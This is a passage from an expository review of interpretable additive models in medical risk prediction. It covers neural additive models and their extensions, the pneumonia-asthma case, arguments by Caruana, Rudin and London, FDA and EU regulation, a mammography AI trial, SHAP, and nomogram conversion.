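Agarwal and colleagues also used a NAM inside a larger model to estimate how much different Covid-19 treatments helped different patients. In a simplified version with one drug, the model is

log-odds of death = a(x) + β(x) × z

where x stands for the patient's features and z is 1 if the patient received the drug and 0 if not. The NAM computes β(x), the drug's estimated effect on this patient's log-odds, as a sum of curves. A negative value means that the drug appears to lower the risk of death.

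The data don't include the benefit β for any patient, because each patient either received the drug or did not, so an ordinary GAM cannot be fitted to β directly. Instead, the larger model predicts whether the patient will die, and backpropagation uses the error in that prediction to adjust the curves that make up β. This is possible because the NAM is differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how a small change in any weight affects the final prediction.

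Agarwal and colleagues trained the model on records of over 3,000 Covid-19 patients. One feature was the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell, which rises with inflammation and severe disease. As the ratio rose, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants and of NSAIDs such as ibuprofen fell, and the estimated benefit of glucocorticoids, which suppress inflammation, rose slightly. The researchers consider these patterns medically plausible.

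Because the data are observational, the curves do not establish the drugs' effects. Doctors decided who received each drug, and treated and untreated patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded. For example, if doctors gave anticoagulants to severely inflamed patients mainly when they already had dangerous clots, the drugs would look less useful in that group even if they worked equally well in everyone. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the curves of a NAM do not show the effect of an intervention. A randomised trial could test the pattern and would provide stronger evidence than a plausible biological explanation.

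### Large datasets and pairwise terms

NAMs revived interest in additive models among deep-learning researchers, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025), and many extensions followed. Some aim to reduce the computation needed for training, which involves fitting a network for every feature and often averaging dozens of copies of the whole model.

Chang and colleagues built NODE-GAM from decision trees that backpropagation can train. An ordinary tree cannot be trained this way because choosing a feature and cutting it at a threshold are all-or-nothing decisions. NODE-GAM makes the cut gradual and starts each tree with a weighted mixture of features, which narrows to a single feature during training. A tree's output can feed only into later trees that use the same feature, so the finished model is a GAM. A version with two features per tree produces a GA2M and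 selects the pairs during training, without a separate step such as FAST.

The NODE-GAM paper compared the methods on six datasets with more than 500,000 rows each, none of them clinical. On a computer with 120 GB of memory, the spline software failed on five of the six, and the EBM could not run on the one with 2,000 features. On the five datasets where the EBM ran, NODE-GAM's error was lower by an average of 0.5% without pairwise interactions and 3.6% with them. On medium-sized datasets, including MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III, the methods performed similarly. Hospitals with datasets of that size would therefore gain little accuracy from switching to NODE-GAM.

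NODE-GAM can also learn from patients whose outcomes are unknown. Chang and colleagues hid 15% of the input values, trained the model to fill them in, and then trained it to predict outcomes from a few labelled cases. Pretraining helped on six of seven datasets, most on MIMIC-II (about 6%). With few labels, the pretrained model beat the EBM on three of six datasets.

*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) puts more emphasis on keeping pairwise terms readable. It has one network for each curve and one for each heat map, and trains them in three stages. It first fits all the curves and removes those that hardly improve predictions on held-out data. It then ranks the possible pairs with FAST, fits the best ones to the residuals and removes the weak ones. Finally, it adjusts all the remaining networks together.

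A pair is eligible only if at least one of its features still has a curve. If 10 of 46 features keep their curves, this rule reduces the number of possible pairs from 1,035 to 405. However, GAMI-Net then cannot find two features that matter only in combination, because their separate curves are flat.

GAMI-Net also limits the ambiguity, seen in the two-drug example, about which effects belong to the curves and which to the heat maps. It fits the curves first, so each drug has a rising curve. Later in training, it penalises the average product of a curve and its heat map, which makes the heat map less likely to absorb part of the curve's effect.

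### Uncertainty and monotonic curves

A NAM's curve can look as definite in a range with three patients as in one with thousands. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) add a credible interval to each curve, a band that should contain the true curve with a stated probability. Their method, LA-NAM, trains the networks and then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. If many sets of weights fit almost equally well, the band is wide. Each feature also has its own penalty, which is learned from the data during training. A large penalty flattens an uninformative feature's curve, effectively removing that feature from the model.

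On a heart disease dataset with 270 patients, the typical probability assigned to the outcome that occurred was about 66% with a NAM and 72% with LA-NAM. Overconfidence is most likely on small datasets like this one. To keep the calculation manageable, LA-NAM treats the uncertainty in each network as independent of the others. The uncertainty in a prediction is then the sum of the variances of the curves, and a doctor can see which feature is responsible for it. But the bands leave out uncertainty about how to divide an effect between two correlated features, so they can be too narrow for those features.

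Sometimes experts know that a curve should only rise or only fall. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) studies the monotonic NAM, which penalises any slope in the wrong direction. The algorithm increases the penalty and retrains the model until the violations disappear. The method can also require one feature to have a steeper curve than another. In credit scoring, for instance, a recent missed payment should count for more than an old one.

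A curve can dip by chance even when the true relation always rises, especially at high values, where cases are often rare and the true curve may be nearly flat. Chen and Zhang simulated 10,000 cases at a time from a relation that always rises, and the average outcome fell at some point in 0.7% to 29.8% of the simulations, depending on the settings. But some dips in clinical data are real. In MIMIC-II, the NAM's curve for bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, falls at values above 50, and Agarwal and colleagues think this is because these patients receive dialysis and other intensive treatment. A monotonic model would hide the drop and overestimate these patients' risk under current care.

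### Survival times and patient subgroups

Doctors may need to know when an event is likely as well as whether it will happen. Survival models estimate the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at a given time among patients who have not yet had it. They can also use patients who left a study before the event occurred. Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ADHAM*, combine one hazard function per feature as follows:

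hazard at time t = w₁(x) × h₁(t, x₁) + … + wₚ(x) × hₚ(t, xₚ)

Each h depends on time and one feature, and is the same for all patients. The weights w add up to 1 and differ between patients. A neural network uses all the features to estimate how likely a patient is to belong to each of several subgroups, and each subgroup has its own set of weights.

ADHAM thus keeps one readable function per feature, drawn as a curve over time for each value of the feature, but it is not a GAM in the strict sense because a feature's contribution also depends on a weight that varies between patients. If temperature has a weight of 0.4 in one patient and 0.1 in another, the same fever adds four times as much to the first patient's hazard. A reader can inspect the subgroup weights but has no simple graph of the network that assigns patients to subgroups.

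The functions also mean something different from the curves of a NAM. Ketenci and colleagues train each one separately, as if its feature were the only one available. This makes the functions more stable, because correlated features cannot distort each other's functions. But the function for age then includes the effects of diseases that become more common with age, which backfitting would try to separate out.

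ADHAM had the best result among the interpretable models on 9 of 27 measures across two public benchmarks and the records of patients with chronic kidney disease. TimeNA2M, a NAM for survival times with pairwise terms, did equally well. In one benchmark, merging similar subgroups reduced their number from 100 to between 11 and 19 with almost no loss of accuracy. Extra penalties during training improved ADHAM's ranking of patients but slightly worsened its calibration, which is a drawback for doctors who use a fixed risk threshold.

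### From curves to bands and hills

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) lets a feature's contribution depend on the rest of the patient's record. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert fits its own curve. A gate, which takes all the features as input, sets each expert's weight for a given patient. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of the experts' outputs, so it always lies between the lowest and highest expert curves.

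The graph for a feature is therefore a band, and a reader cannot tell from the feature's value alone where in the band a patient falls. The width of the band shows how much the rest of the record could matter. A penalty on the differences between experts controls this width, and a large enough penalty makes the experts identical, which turns the model into an ordinary GAM.

To measure additivity, Xiong and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in each feature's contribution is explained by that feature's own value, then average these shares over the features. A GAM scores 1. The table shows their results on California house prices.

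| Penalty | Additivity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

An ordinary NAM had an error of 0.572 on the same data, so the new design has no advantage once it is fully additive, and its improvement comes from letting features interact. Xiong and colleagues recommend a penalty of 0.1, at which over 40% of the variation in a typical feature's contribution comes from other features. They count one graph per feature as the full explanation, compared with a heat map for every pair in a GA2M, but this omits the gate. A doctor who wanted to know why a patient was near the top of a band would also have to examine the gate.

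In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the curves and heat maps of existing models are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. A bivariate additive model (BAM) adds up a few simple heat maps, 15 in the main tests. Each has a single smooth hill or valley, described by eight numbers that give its height, position, angle and widths. Training determines which two features each map uses.

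Each map is easy to read, but there is no longer one curve per feature. If age appears in four maps, a reader has to combine all four to see its effect, which depends on the values of the other features in those maps. A map amounts to a single curve only if training selects the same feature twice.

This design works well when interactions are strong. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, BAM had an error of 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with them. BAM had no such advantage on the one health dataset, on diabetes, where its AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.825 for logistic regression and 0.829 for an EBM without pairs. Koike compared the graphs by eye on data about Titanic passengers but did not test whether clinicians or other users understand the hills better than ordinary curves.

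## The case for additive models in medicine

The main reason to draw a risk model as a set of graphs is to let people look for dangerous mistakes before doctors use it. The computer scientists Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University are leading advocates of this view. Caruana starts from a project in which researchers rejected their most accurate model as too risky for patients. Rudin adds that developers rarely have to give up accuracy to get a model that people can check.

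### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a project at several institutions to test machine learning on medical problems, including predicting the risk of death from pneumonia. The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would estimate each patient's risk before doctors decided whether to admit them. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, so it ranked about 9 more of every 100 pairs of patients correctly. On a second dataset, the 14,199 patients in the 2015 study, the network's AUROC was only about 0.02 higher.

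The team also trained a system that produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but anyone could read the rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. They suggested that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help early, and that hospitals treated them as high-risk, often sending them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 2015 paper presents the role of intensive care as fact, but in Caruana's talk it is the explanation the doctors thought most likely.

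The rule described the records correctly but was dangerous to use for deciding admissions. A model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk could lead doctors to send them home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew of possible fixes, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to correct it. Checking the rules was only a limited safeguard, because the network was more accurate and could have found patterns that the rule system had missed.

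The team therefore used logistic regression instead of the network. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

### What the 2015 model showed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on the second dataset, where it was slightly more accurate than a random forest or boosted trees. Its graph for asthma immediately showed the old pattern, a negative contribution for patients with the condition.

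The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause, since these patients may also get earlier care and more aggressive treatment. They recommended investigating further and, if the suspicion was confirmed, removing or redrawing the two graphs, a remedy that depends on interpreting the curves causally. In a 2017 talk, Caruana mentioned heart disease instead of chronic lung disease. Either way, the 1990s rules had not revealed these patterns, and Caruana believes that the neural network had learned them too.

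Other graphs showed how hospital staff had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered all such rates as zero. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, which suggests that doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. In the hospital readmission model, 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk. Many patients with this number of visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week.

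None of these patterns is simply an error. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model to predict fewer deaths among asthmatic patients, because under current care fewer of them die. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen without that care. The same model can therefore suit one purpose and be dangerous for another, and people need to see what it has learned to judge whether it is safe for their purpose.

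### The argument step by step

The advocates' argument has four premises:

1. Medical records reflect the care patients received as well as how ill they were.
2. Test patients usually received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model can do well in testing and still be unsafe for deciding who gets that care.
3. People who can see the whole model can find such patterns and judge whether they matter.
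4. A post-hoc explanation of a black-box model is no substitute, because it may not match what the model computes.

An example shows why testing fails here. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, and that 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 5%. It looks well calibrated for this group because about 5% of the asthmatic patients in the test set also die. A model that predicted 20%, the risk a doctor needs to know before sending someone home, would look badly wrong. External validation at a second hospital would not reveal the problem if that hospital also sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care. An experiment that varied the care could reveal it, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' treatment to collect better data is usually unethical.

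Test results can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. Rudin and colleagues describe an example from in vitro fertilisation in which many obvious cases in the test set inflated the AUROC, making the model look more useful than it would be on difficult cases.

Being able to inspect a model helps only if someone recognises the problem. The asthma rule was an easy case because, as Caruana admits, nobody needs medical training to question it. A pattern that matched doctors' expectations would attract much less attention, even if it also came from past treatment. The chest pain and lung disease graphs are somewhat better evidence for the method, because the researchers found those patterns without knowing what to look for.

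Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary when little is at stake or when a person can verify the output, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A doctor can compare the outline with the image, but cannot look at a patient and verify that the risk of death is 10% rather than 20%. The argument for interpretable models therefore applies strongly to risk prediction. Rudin and colleagues suggest GAMs for large sets of medical records with many continuous measurements, and short decision trees and point scores for other kinds of tabular data.

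### Explanations that differ from the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases. If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

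An explanation can also predict a black box's output well while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS used only the other two. Similarly, a medical explanation might attribute a patient's low predicted risk to asthma when the network was relying on wheezing. A developer who then corrected the network's use of asthma would leave the fault in place.

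This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model with a simpler one. It is weaker against methods such as SHAP, which explain one prediction at a time. Rudin would still prefer to call their results summaries of predictions, because they show how predictions vary with the features but not how the model combines them. In an additive model, readers can see how the features are combined, because the model sums their contributions.

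Rudin also argues that a readable model is easier to combine with information that is not in the database. For example, the pneumonia model has a feature for admission from a nursing home but none for living alone. A doctor who can see the model's features knows that the score does not directly account for a patient having nobody at home to help, and can allow for it separately. With a proprietary score, the doctor might not know whether to adjust.

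She also objects that typing errors are likely when a model needs many inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. But this is an argument for small models, because at the same error rate 37% of forms for a GAM with 46 features would also contain a mistake, although the doctor could see which value had produced a surprising contribution.

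### Whether readable models are less accurate

The 1990s team gave up some accuracy when it chose logistic regression. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful features. She argues that once such data has been preprocessed, even logistic regression or a short list of rules often does as well as a complex method.

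One possible reason is that many different models can fit the same table about equally well. Rudin and colleagues call the collection of nearly best models the Rashomon set, borrowing a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. They also expect an explanation of a black box to lose accuracy and a glass-box model to keep it, because the explanation has to imitate one model, while the developer of a glass-box model can choose any member of the set. However, the size of the set is hard to know in advance, so a developer still has to fit a readable model and test it.

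Rudin's other reason is that most comparisons run each algorithm on a fixed dataset. In practice, developers study the results, correct the data and retrain the model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger improvements came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors and false assumptions. Similarly, a developer who sees the heart-rate graph in the pneumonia model can ask the hospital for the missing measurements.

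The grid project is good evidence that correcting the data can matter more than choosing the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the model has to be interpretable, since developers can find some faults in black boxes too. Rudin cites researchers who noticed that their neural network for X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's anatomy. She acknowledges that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this fault.

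She also thinks people believe in the trade-off on poor evidence. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated it with a chart showing more accurate methods as less explainable, but the chart had no units and wasn't based on data. A fair comparison would also need modern methods on both sides, not a 1984 decision-tree algorithm against a 2018 deep network.

Rudin has worked on high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has not found one that required a black box. This is one researcher's experience, and she accepts that there may be exceptions. She also concedes that interpretable models often take more computation and expert time. When a decision could seriously harm someone, she thinks the extra work is better than risking a flawed model.

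### What regulators require

Advocates can also point out that regulators increasingly expect medical software to explain how it reaches its results. Much of that explanation is easy to provide with an additive model. But neither the current US guidance nor the European Union's AI Act requires a glass-box model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, and the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics.

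Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and its validation in plain language, and report relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. The software can use machine learning, and the FDA's recommendations apply regardless of how complex it is or whether it is proprietary.

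In one of the FDA's examples, a hypothetical program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It fails the review criterion partly because doctors cannot tell which variables most influenced its suggestions, and partly because it does not adequately disclose its inputs or the details of its datasets. A GAM would automatically show which variables were most influential, but its developer would still have to disclose the inputs and dataset details. A black box with a post-hoc explanation might also pass, because the FDA does not specify how closely the information about key variables must match the model's computation.

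A readable model is not exempt from FDA device rules when it supports urgent decisions, because the FDA assumes that doctors will not have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same program as a device if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The FDA also treats sepsis alarms as devices, and it might well do the same for a model that helps doctors decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient that day. However, the 2026 guidance is more open to risk scores than the 2022 version, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

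The AI Act's main transparency duty is in Article 13, whose current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not prescribe any type of model. The appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques as one way to help meet the duty, so a black box with post-hoc explanations could still comply.

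These requirements do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than previously scheduled. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, from 2 December 2027.

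The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. This right is limited to systems listed in Annex III (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*), so it would not cover a risk model that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Where the right applies, the organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which it could do without displaying the whole model.

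Rudin criticised the EU's data protection law for requiring only an explanation, without making clear whether it had to be accurate or complete. She suggested a stricter rule for certain high-stakes decisions, under which nobody could deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make developers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, so that buyers could see what the black box added.

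Even the stricter rule would have allowed the 1990s team to use its neural network on the first pneumonia dataset, because the network scored 0.86 and the readable models the team had tried did worse. The team rejected the network anyway, on safety grounds. Caruana's argument therefore supports a stronger requirement than Rudin's, because it can justify choosing a less accurate model that doctors can check.

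## The case for opaque models judged by testing

A hospital that gives up accuracy to get a readable model will misjudge some patients whom a more accurate model would have got right. Critics of that choice would rather use an opaque model if it performs well in thorough testing. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View, which holds that a clinician may rely on a black-box model without an explanation once it has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. Holm disagrees with the view but names its main defenders as the philosopher Alex John London (2019) and the medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021).

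### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London starts with the example of drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, which understands the forces on a bridge well enough to justify each design choice. Medical theories are much less reliable, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

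Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them high doses of beta-carotene. They stopped the trial early because the treated group had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

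Doctors' judgement is opaque too. A doctor who decides a standard treatment is wrong for an elderly patient with several diseases draws on experience nobody else can inspect. Developers can at least measure and improve an algorithm's accuracy. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless some other benefit makes up for the diagnoses those models miss.

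The comparison with drugs is limited because a risk model's performance partly depends on how staff record data and treat patients, whereas aspirin relieves pain in much the same way in every hospital. The comparison also supports using a model only if the evidence for it is as good as the evidence for a drug, and a high AUROC on stored records is much weaker evidence. London accepts this and asks for tests on several datasets, trials against standard care that measure outcomes important to patients, and regular audits afterwards. Regulators would approve a model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific disease.

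### Objections to explanations and objections to glass boxes

London's argument applies to glass-box models as well as to post-hoc explanations. In the asthma case, London thinks the neural network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, which was all its data could support. Every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment, so correcting the asthma term would not make the rest of the model estimate risk without treatment. With full records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would show that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

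London also worries that a readable model encourages people to treat its patterns as causes. In one readmission model, a negative cocaine test raised the predicted risk, but this does not tell a hospital how to prevent readmission. The warning is reasonable, but reading a simple model also showed the pneumonia researchers that they were about to use their data for the wrong question.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, make a narrower case. They object to post-hoc explanations, which they say give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. Changing a few pixels of an image can produce a quite different explanation, and an approximate explanation can mislead people trying to find the cause of a mistake. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports similar instability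 and poor fidelity in cancer software. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials rather than explanations, at least for riskier devices.

They exempt glass-box models from their main criticism. They accept that simpler models can be good enough for predictions from structured patient records, and expect them to lose accuracy mainly with images and genetic sequences. For a network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, they put accuracy first. But if a model decided which patients got scarce dialysis machines, they would prefer a glass box even if it were somewhat less accurate, because a fair procedure needs rules that people can know in advance. The same reasoning would apply to a pneumonia model in a hospital short of beds.

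Holm reports that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam see some value in post-hoc explanations for developing models, but not for justifying individual predictions. They would rely on validation in many different populations and on evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not fare disproportionately badly. One reason to distrust explanations, according to Holm, is that a heat map can show which part of a lung scan influenced a network but not what the network detected there, and doctors tend to assume that it detected what they see.

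Holm replies that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. If an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with breast cancer, her doctor can tell her how accurate the system is, but not why it ranks this option above the others. An additive risk model would only partly help, because it shows which features raise her risk but not which treatment would lower it.

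More recent work still emphasizes testing but sets a higher standard for it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that accuracy does not show that a model helps, so researchers should compare how clinicians perform with and without it. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using, which had an AUROC of only 0.63 in external validation.

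### A randomised trial of an opaque system

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence for the Validation View. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped them find suspicious areas. The software, Transpara, uses a convolutional neural network (described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), so nobody can read its computation as a set of curves.

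The table combines Gommers and colleagues' results with the detection rates that Sánchez gives for the same trial.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if its rate was at most 20% higher than the standard procedure's. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI procedure passed. The trial did not establish that the AI procedure reduces interval cancers.

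Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI (6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women). Most of the improvement comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. AI did cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

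An additive model was not an option here. A mammogram has millions of pixels, and the brightness of any one means little by itself. If the woman had stood a few millimetres to the left, almost every pixel would have a different value, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. The trial is strong evidence that testing can justify an opaque system, but not that it can justify choosing one over a readable model of similar accuracy, because that choice did not arise. People can also check this system's output for themselves.

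A trial also tests only one version of a product. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. In the trial, that score determined which mammograms two radiologists read, so an update could change which ones they read. Researchers who ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites also had to recalibrate its threshold because the data differed from earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

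### How SHAP relates to an additive model

Some developers keep the black box but divide each prediction into contributions like those of a GAM, usually with SHAP. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies and found that SHAP with tree ensembles was the most popular approach for tables of health records. Only a minority of the studies reported validation involving clinicians.

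SHAP calculates a patient's contributions as follows:

1. Start with the model's average prediction over all patients.
2. Fix one feature at this patient's value, take the other features from the rest of the data, and record how much the average prediction changes.
3. Fix a second feature as well, then a third, until the average equals the patient's own prediction.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average each feature's changes.

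With 46 features there are about 70 trillion sets of features to consider, so software often estimates the result. The interventional form of SHAP takes the values of the other features from randomly chosen patients, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic.

For a GAM, interventional SHAP returns the model's own curves, but only on the log-odds scale. Fixing age at 86 replaces the average of the age curve f with f(86) and leaves the other curves' contributions unchanged. The prediction therefore changes by f(86) minus that average, regardless of the order in which features are fixed. In a centred model the average is zero, so the SHAP value is f(86) itself, which is +0.35 in the pneumonia example. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that interventional SHAP recovers any GAM without interactions, however strongly its features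 depend on each other.

For a black box, SHAP has to divide interactions among the features. In the earlier two-drug example, the log-odds are −1 for patients on both drugs and −3 for everyone else, with an average of −2.5. For a patient who takes both, fixing drug A first raises the average from −2.5 to −2, a change of 0.5. If drug B is fixed first, adding drug A raises the prediction from −2 to −1, a change of 1. The SHAP value of drug A is the average of these two changes, +0.75.

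For a patient who takes only drug A, the same calculation gives drug A +0.25, although it is harmless alone. The value is positive because half of the patients in the average also take drug B. A doctor who saw only the +0.25 might stop a safe drug. The additive fit to the same data gives drug A +0.5 in both patients. This is also wrong, but the doctor can see that the model has no term for the combination.

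Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP to give separate values to groups of features. When the extended method includes values for pairs, it recovers a GA2M exactly. But fully describing a random forest that predicted people's incomes required interactions among many features at once, which nobody could read from a few graphs.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns about unrealistic combinations of patient features. To explain a prediction for a pregnant woman, SHAP may run the model on a pregnant 86-year-old. This is harmless in a GAM, since the pregnancy term is the same at any age. A black box has no such patients in its training data, so its prediction is arbitrary, yet that prediction becomes part of the explanation. Molnar and colleagues advise developers to start with simple models, move on to GAMs,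 and use a more complex model only if it meaningfully improves performance.

### Turning a black box into a nomogram

Another middle course replaces the black box altogether. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, test a method called PRiSM. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each feature and converts the total into a risk. PRiSM builds one as follows:

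1. Set one feature to the same value for every training patient, and average the black box's log-odds. Repeating this for other values gives a curve.
2. Do the same for each pair of features and subtract the two curves, which leaves a pairwise term.
3. Use the patients' actual outcomes to select and weight the terms, with a penalty (LASSO) that removes weak ones.

In the drug example, the first two steps give each drug a contribution of +0.5 or −0.5 and show the remaining ±0.5 in a heat map, so the combination stays visible. PRiSM discards interactions among three or more features.

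Pigot and colleagues used US registry data on 50,356 adults who had heart transplants, of whom 10.0% died within a year. They trained models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, tuned them on those from 2017 to 2019, and validated them on 9,255 transplants from 2020 to 2022. This was a demanding test, because the share of patients in intensive care before the transplant had risen from 29.5% in the training period to 55.1%. Of the five original models, four used 22 features and the fifth, a published risk score called IMPACT, used 12.

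A nomogram passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for its AUROC was above a limit, set at 0.5 plus 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5. The neural network's AUROC was 0.645, so the limit was 0.6305. The researchers also made shorter nomograms, in which small neural networks relearned the curves from patients' outcomes.

| Original model | AUROC | Nomogram AUROC (terms) | Short nomogram AUROC (terms) | Did the short one pass? |
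|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 (9) | 0.620 (5) | No |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 (21) | 0.625 (9) | Yes |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 (30) | 0.641 (10) | No |
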